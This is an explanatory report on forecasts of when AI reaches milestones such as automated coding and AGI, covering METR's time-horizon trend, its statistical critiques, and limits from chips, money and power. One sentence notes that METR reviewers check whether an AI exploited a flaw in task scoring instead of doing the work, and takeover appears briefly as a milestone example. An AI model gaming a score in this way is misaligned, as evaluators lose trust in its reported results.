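# The best arguments for and against short AI timelines, and how to summarise them fairly

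## What does it mean to say that AI timelines are short?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a named milestone, such as writing software without human help or doing nearly all intellectual work. People with short timelines think their milestone is more likely than not to arrive within about five years. People with long timelines think it is probably at least ten years away. If short timelines are right, governments, companies and safety researchers have less time to prepare. The debate became more urgent in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that people who used to expect the most extreme dangers in perhaps a decade now expected them in the next few years, though many premises of their case remained hotly contested.

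An AI timeline is a forecast of when a particular milestone will be reached, but people often don't say which milestone they mean. Two forecasters who both say "2030" may have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a newsletter post on the latest forecasts, headed part of the discussion "Time Until What?" for this reason. The wording of the milestone alone can move a date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a research group that forecasts AI progress, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The gap is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, suggests that respondents may have pictured a few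 jobs, such as the priesthood, staying human whatever machines could do, or may not have thought the questions through.

### The milestones in order

The earliest of the usual milestones is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a more exact test. With no human coders and at most 5% of the company's computing power, the AI must be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. Such a system may be good only at coding and lack what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder that also matches the best human researcher in research taste is a superhuman AI researcher, and could do all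 AI research and development by itself.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader term, meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary a good deal. The AI Futures Project uses the term only informally and instead forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test is whether a system with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, and also too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

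In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defends the word AGI by comparing it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, even though once they are in the mist they won't agree on when they entered it. Ord thinks AI has already reached the mist. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI, and Ord calls this debatable, though he would set the bar somewhat higher.

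In Ord's cloud analogy, superintelligence is the clear air above the cloud. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that leads the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional.

Transformative AI usually comes last in such lists, but it differs from the other milestones because it is defined by AI's effect on the world rather than by what a system can do. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In an influential 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra required an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Under these definitions, the transformation could come before or after superintelligence, depending on how fast people put capable systems to use.

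One person can therefore give an early date for one milestone and a late date for another without contradiction. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Alexander also estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that *could* do 90% of those jobs and AI that *does* even half of them. The median estimate is ten years, partly because the personal computer took about twenty years to spread through most jobs and AI has so far spread faster. Alexander's median for the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is four years. So in most of the futures Alexander imagines, AI passes those geniuses before it does even half of knowledge-work jobs. A reader who asked only when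 AI will change everything could take either the early 2030s or the 2040s as the post's answer.

### A forecast is a spread of probabilities

Even with the milestone fixed, a careful forecaster has a probability distribution over years rather than a single date. The probabilities add up to 100% when they include the chance that the milestone never arrives. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The 80% interval is the range of years that leaves a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. A distribution is skewed when it stretches much further on one side of its peak than on the other, and nearly all AI timelines are skewed towards late dates.

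Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 is a good example. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

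The mode came before the median because the distribution was skewed. The milestone could not arrive in the past, but it could be delayed by decades. Each year after 2028 was less likely than 2028, but together those years held most of the probability. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms together. The most likely single year therefore fell in the current term, while the most likely term was the next one, and neither fact fairly represents the whole distribution.

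Press coverage has confused the two measures. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers had compared the group's old modal year with newer figures based on medians, which made its change of mind look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and had since moved to December 2030.

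Those figures are an illustration and no longer reflect Kokotajlo's views. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post Kokotajlo co-authored, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The largest single influence on these forecasts was a report by METR, a research nonprofit, on how much AI was already speeding up development at the AI company Anthropic.

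Skew also explains how people who broadly share a method can look far apart. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each published a distribution for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
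| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts' 80% intervals started within five months of one another, but their ends were spread over forty years. Lifland's median, January 2030, was about two and a half years after the start of the interval and nearly forty-one years before its end, so giving only the median would have left out most of what Lifland believed.

People can seem to disagree about AI timelines when they are describing the same probability distribution. One speaker might warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another might reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements can be true of one distribution, as they are of Ord's own, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. The first speaker is stressing a possibility that would matter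 enormously, even if most of the probability lies where the second speaker puts it.

### What will happen, and what would happen if nobody slowed down

Forecasts can also be conditional. An unconditional forecast covers everything that might happen, including laws, treaties or company decisions that hold AI back, while a conditional forecast assumes some of those things won't happen. The AI Futures Project now publishes conditional forecasts. In August Lifland and colleagues explained that their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, and admitted that they had been unclear about this. Their supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, but some of them were explicitly assuming no such delays. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

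The condition attached to a forecast can change the answer a good deal. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The forecaster could truthfully say that the milestone is as likely as not by that date if nobody slows development, but that overall it probably won't happen by then.

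The distinction also matters when judging a forecast after its date has passed. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or pace frontier development, followed by an international agreement. If this happened and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, their conditional forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have held. If development continued at full speed and no such researcher appeared, that would count against the forecast. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, also says that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the timelines.

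A forecast of what AI could do differs from a forecast of what it will do, whether or not the forecast is conditional. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded that July, Ord lists fourteen common mistakes, including forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen and using the same words for very different forecasts.

### How "short" and "long" have moved

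The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (*Rising Tide*, April 2025). Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, she writes, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years. In 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

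Many defenders of long timelines now put them at ten to twenty years. Ord treats two forecasts as the opposite ends of the recent debate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Before ChatGPT, a forecast like Erdil's would have been close to what people with short timelines expected.

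The shift may be narrower than it looks from inside the field. A commenter on Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it was people in tech circles whose long timelines had shortened. The commenter reported that when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

The labels "short" and "long" also don't fit everyone. Alexander's median of 2034 for AGI falls between the two. Ord's median of 2038 counts as long, but Ord also sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years and wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. Ord would replace both labels with "broad timelines".

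The two sides nevertheless make different claims about the world. Those who argue for short timelines think AI systems that match top human experts are more likely than not within about five years, because AI's abilities are growing fast and AI is already contributing to its own development. Those who argue for long timelines think such systems, or their large effects on society, are probably at least ten years away. They argue that success on tests overstates what AI can do in real work, and they expect delays from shortages of computing power and data, missing abilities and slow adoption.

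## Do measured trends in AI ability point to an early date?

The most widely used argument for short timelines extrapolates from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person. Since 2019, this length has doubled at fairly regular intervals. If it keeps doubling for another two to four years, AI will be able to complete projects that take a skilled person a year. People with short timelines think such AI would nearly match human experts at most intellectual work.

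The graph comes from METR, the research nonprofit whose report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts in November. The Indian Express' April 2026 feature *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the graph for signs that the boom is speeding up or tailing off. Private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, though the large AI companies give it free computing credits.

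### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. Where METR has no reliable human times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

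An AI system then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then calculates the success rate for each task, which is generally lower for longer tasks.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% success on very short tasks down towards 0% on very long ones. Alexander Barry of METR sets out the formula, which simplifies to:

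p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI so that the curve best fits the results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is close to an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. With those values, the AI has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, about 80% on a 1.2-hour task and about 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is a tenth of its 50% time horizon.

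A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, based on how long the task takes a human. The AI itself usually works several times faster. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

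### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best AI doubling about every seven months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
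| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These models improved faster than a seven-month doubling time would imply. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The confidence intervals, where METR gave them, are in brackets:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
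| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both suites show faster growth in recent years, but the exact rate depends on the tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

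The faster pace surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts in January 2026, when the best model on METR's suite had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

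METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend has held. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is at least twice what the older trend implied for the end of 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months increases task length tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles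 every seven months.

### From a working week to a working year

Suppose that the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, a working week, and that the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon must grow by a factor of 50. Five doublings would multiply it by 32 and six by 64, and the exact answer is 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each they would take about 20 months, and at seven months each about 40. The same sum for other targets, counting from November 2026, gives these dates:

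| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 2.0 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

Because growth is exponential, the dates depend little on the target. Raising the target from one year's work to ten adds only 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. An error in the starting point matters even less. If METR's present figure were double the true one, every date would move back by one doubling time. Requiring 80% reliability would cause a longer delay. If the 80% horizon stayed at a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Claude Opus 4.6, it would reach each target 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the faster rate.

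Long timelines require the trend to slow down, or progress on these tasks to be a poor guide to progress on other work. Choosing a more demanding target isn't enough. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, shows that someone can expect a slowdown and still expect AGI soon. Its author took the recent pace to suggest a median of about three years to AGI, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's successful attempts, would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The pace in METR's November update was still tenfold a year. A fitted line doesn't show what causes the trend, so whether computing power, money and data can sustain that pace is a separate question.

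METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential in its early stages. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one we cannot tell from the data where a ceiling might be.

### Why no horizon clearly amounts to AGI

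Nobody knows which row of the table, if any, corresponds to AGI. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day's work in every job. Its human testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on a project for years can do in an hour what takes a newcomer much longer, so matching the newcomer on an eight-hour task is easier than matching the experienced employee for a day.

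The horizon also varies by field. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, meaning factors of a hundred, a thousand or more. A field in which AI's horizon was a hundred times shorter than in software would be 6.6 doublings behind. If it improved at the same rate as software, it would reach the same level two years after software did if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or nearly four years after if they doubled every seven. If it improved more slowly, the delay would have no obvious limit, and we could infer little about the date for AGI from the date for software.

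It is also unclear what counts as a very long task. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that people cannot easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a complex system may be a long task because each repair exposes a new problem. Perhaps most year-long projects can be divided into pieces of a few days, as long as someone keeps track of the whole. AI could then take over such projects at a horizon well below 2,000 hours. But some work may depend on experience that a person builds up over many years, and an AI could pass a year-long software test without being able to learn in that way.

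### A second measure of progress

METR's trend rests on one collection of tasks, so it helps to have a measure that draws on many. Most benchmarks (standard tests of AI) are useful only for a short time, because they can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or between models that can answer nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

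The index uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods also used in standardised exams. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, from the pattern of scores. When some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. This puts models from different years on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The scale has no natural unit, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine so many benchmarks only because it doesn't tie a model's ability to anything as easy to interpret as hours of human work. The index can help show whether progress has sped up, but no score on it corresponds to "a year's work", so a forecaster who wants a date must first translate the scores into something else.

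To test whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares models from before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Epoch found acceleration on three measures. It did not find the same acceleration on a fourth, the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but had only about a year of earlier data for it. The first three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The results support METR's finding of faster growth since 2024 on the kind of task METR uses. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

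Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that benchmarks can answer this question. Lewis argues that a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but doesn't show how much better. One extra point might reflect a large or small gain in ability, so a rising or bending line of scores needn't mean that ability itself is accelerating. Time horizons seem less exposed to this objection because they are measured in units of time, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But doubling a task's length may not always make it harder by the same amount.

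### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in a task's length adds the same amount to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Most of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within this flat range, so the graph probably overstates that advance.

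Their result does little to weaken the overall trend. The flat stretch is far below today's horizons, and the new curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models in the data. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also gave each AI an ability score without converting it back into hours, and the rescaled scores matched METR's results almost perfectly (R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). The steady rise therefore doesn't depend on treating every hour of human time alike.

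The extrapolation is more open to doubt than the measured trend. No task in the data was longer than about 30 hours, so the whole stretch from 40 hours to 2,000 lies outside the range studied, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same line. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, horizons could jump from weeks to years with only a modest gain in ability. If it climbs more steeply, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving.

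### The human testers and the tasks

Other critics object to how METR measured human performance. Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) criticises METR's sample of testers and its artificial tasks. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that people worked under an eight-hour limit and that METR based its task lengths only on those who persisted and succeeded.

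Ignoring failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The testers' lack of background makes tasks look longer, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the tasks would take a professional who knew the project. If the net error is the same proportion for every task, it doesn't change the doubling time. Halving every task's length, for example, would halve every AI's horizon, and the line on the graph would shift down but keep the same slope.

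An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and long tasks have the weakest measurements. In the January 2026 suite, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Barry calculates that 80% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In data this noisy, the largest values are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction reduced those horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Even a 60% reduction is only 1.3 doublings, which would delay the extrapolated dates by about five months at the current pace.

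A deeper problem is that the tasks are artificial, and this kind of arithmetic cannot settle it. METR rates its tasks on sixteen factors that make work messy. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8. METR acknowledges that, unlike real work, its tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and involve little outside context. It partly answers the problem by pointing to similar exponential trends that it has found in other domains, though at different levels. But the models in the November update fell short of people on tasks that needed judgement. Ramez Naam also argues, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on the trend.

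### Running out of hard tasks

A test can measure an AI's ability precisely only if it includes tasks that the AI usually fails. By early 2026 METR's suite had too few such tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours with that suite were unreliable.

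With so few hard tasks left, small statistical decisions began to matter. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tried other reasonable curves and found that they cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by as much as 100%. One cause is that the logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve and stretch it towards longer tasks. Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the new record was strictly better.

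The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. Overall, Barry judges that reasonable changes to the statistical method generally give estimates within METR's confidence intervals, and that the intervals are wide mainly because there are so few tasks.

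This is a good reason not to read much into the gap between one model and the next, but it matters less for the long-run trend because the growth is so large. METR's estimates rise from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 1,440. That is 10.5 doublings in a little over three years, or one about every 3.7 months. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, there would still have been 9.2 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months.

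The longer tasks in METR's November suite should make it easier to measure the newest models, but measurement will become difficult again as models improve. Timing several professionals on a task that takes a month is slow and expensive, so the next points on the graph will probably depend more on estimates of how long people would take. METR says in the full title of its update that the abilities it tracks are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

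## Can computing power, money and data keep growing fast enough?

METR's trend will last only as long as its causes do. AI companies have improved their models in four main ways. They have paid for larger training runs, mostly in pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They have also added reinforcement learning, let models think for longer before answering, and found better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. All four take computing power, even the search for better algorithms, which requires experiments.

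The first four growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The estimate for training algorithms comes from the LessWrong post *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, and the figure for the fall in prices comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5 times higher |
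| Cost of training it | 3.5 times higher |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times higher |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times higher |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | about 3 times higher |
| Price of reaching a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times lower |

Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, which accounts for the growth in training compute. Most of that growth therefore comes from higher spending rather than better chips. If training runs use five times as much compute each year, and better algorithms let each unit of compute do three times as much, "effective compute" grows about 15-fold a year.

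Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Why growth may slow between 2028 and 2032

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* concludes that we will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly, and it describes 2028 to 2032 as a possible make-or-break period. The AI industry has grown quickly so far by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. If it keeps growing at current rates, it will already be using a huge fraction of all three by 2032, leaving little more to take. Further growth would then have to wait for new chip factories and better chips. Money could also become harder to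 find, since training a single model at the next scale might cost $1 trillion or more.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

This is why many forecasters give AGI a higher chance per year before the window closes than after it. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so it is reasonable to assume that the chance of reaching that amount in a given year is roughly proportional to the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that year. If spending on training stopped growing and only chips improved, training compute would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, and would take four years to grow as much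 as it now does in one. A forecaster who gave AGI a 12% chance per year before the slowdown would give it about 3% per year afterwards.

That drop is too steep if algorithms keep improving threefold every year regardless of compute. Effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold, and the forecaster's 12% would fall only to between 6% and 7%. The argument also provides no evidence for or against the original 12%. Someone who thinks that no amount of scaling will produce AGI with current methods has no reason to expect it before 2032.

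### When the leading companies run out of spare chips

It is possible to estimate when the window closes. Suppose AI companies use a share s of the world's supply of AI chips, their use grows by a factor g each year, and the supply grows by a factor h. After t years their share is s × (g/h)^t. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g/h)

The inputs come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock had tripled during 2025. With s = 0.2, g = 4 and h = 3, the answer is 1.61 / 0.288, or 5.6 years after the end of 2025, in August 2031.

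Other leading companies want chips too. Median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 38% of the 16 million or so then in operation. The table shows how the date moves with the starting share and the two growth rates:

| Companies and starting share | Their growth (g) | Supply growth (h) | Years from end of 2025 | Share reaches 100% |
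|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 4 | 3 | 5.6 | August 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | mid-2029 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 3 | 2.5 | 8.8 | late 2034 |
| All five, 38% | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | spring 2029 |
| All five, 38% | 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | early 2028 |

Most of these dates fall between 2028 and 2032, but they depend heavily on the gap between g and h. If the two companies' use grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, they would have more than five extra years. If it grew no faster than supply, they would never run out. In practice, shortages would begin before any share reached 100%, because other users would bid for the remaining chips.

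If the leading companies ran out of spare chips, progress could continue, but their compute could grow only as fast as the supply, say 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold. That is about a third slower on a logarithmic scale. The greater difficulty is keeping supply growing that fast. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading companies had absorbed the spare chips, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. Even doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. But Epoch doesn't expect an abrupt halt in 2029, since even flat investment would add to the stock of chips for years and researchers could keep training new models.

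### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the argument in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by how much compute researchers have for experiments. Horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which in their model implies that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons.

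Under OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

Those dates are too late because they start from the old seven-month doubling time. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins. The proportional rule is still useful, and it implies that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2. If the recent trend held, the horizon would reach a working year in July 2028, so a slowdown in 2029 would not delay that milestone, but it could add years to any that needed a much longer horizon.

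The evidence for the rule is modest. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the rule predicts, but levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. Their model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a surge from automated researchers.

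### Chips, memory, electricity and finance

Chip manufacturing is the tightest limit in 2026, though the component in shortest supply has changed. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations. Memory and packaging therefore limited production, while plenty of logic chips could still be diverted from phones and computers.

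Much of that slack has since gone, at least in N3, the newest widely used process from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. It can't expand quickly because it first has to build more cleanroom space. Moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin processors, if there were enough memory for them.

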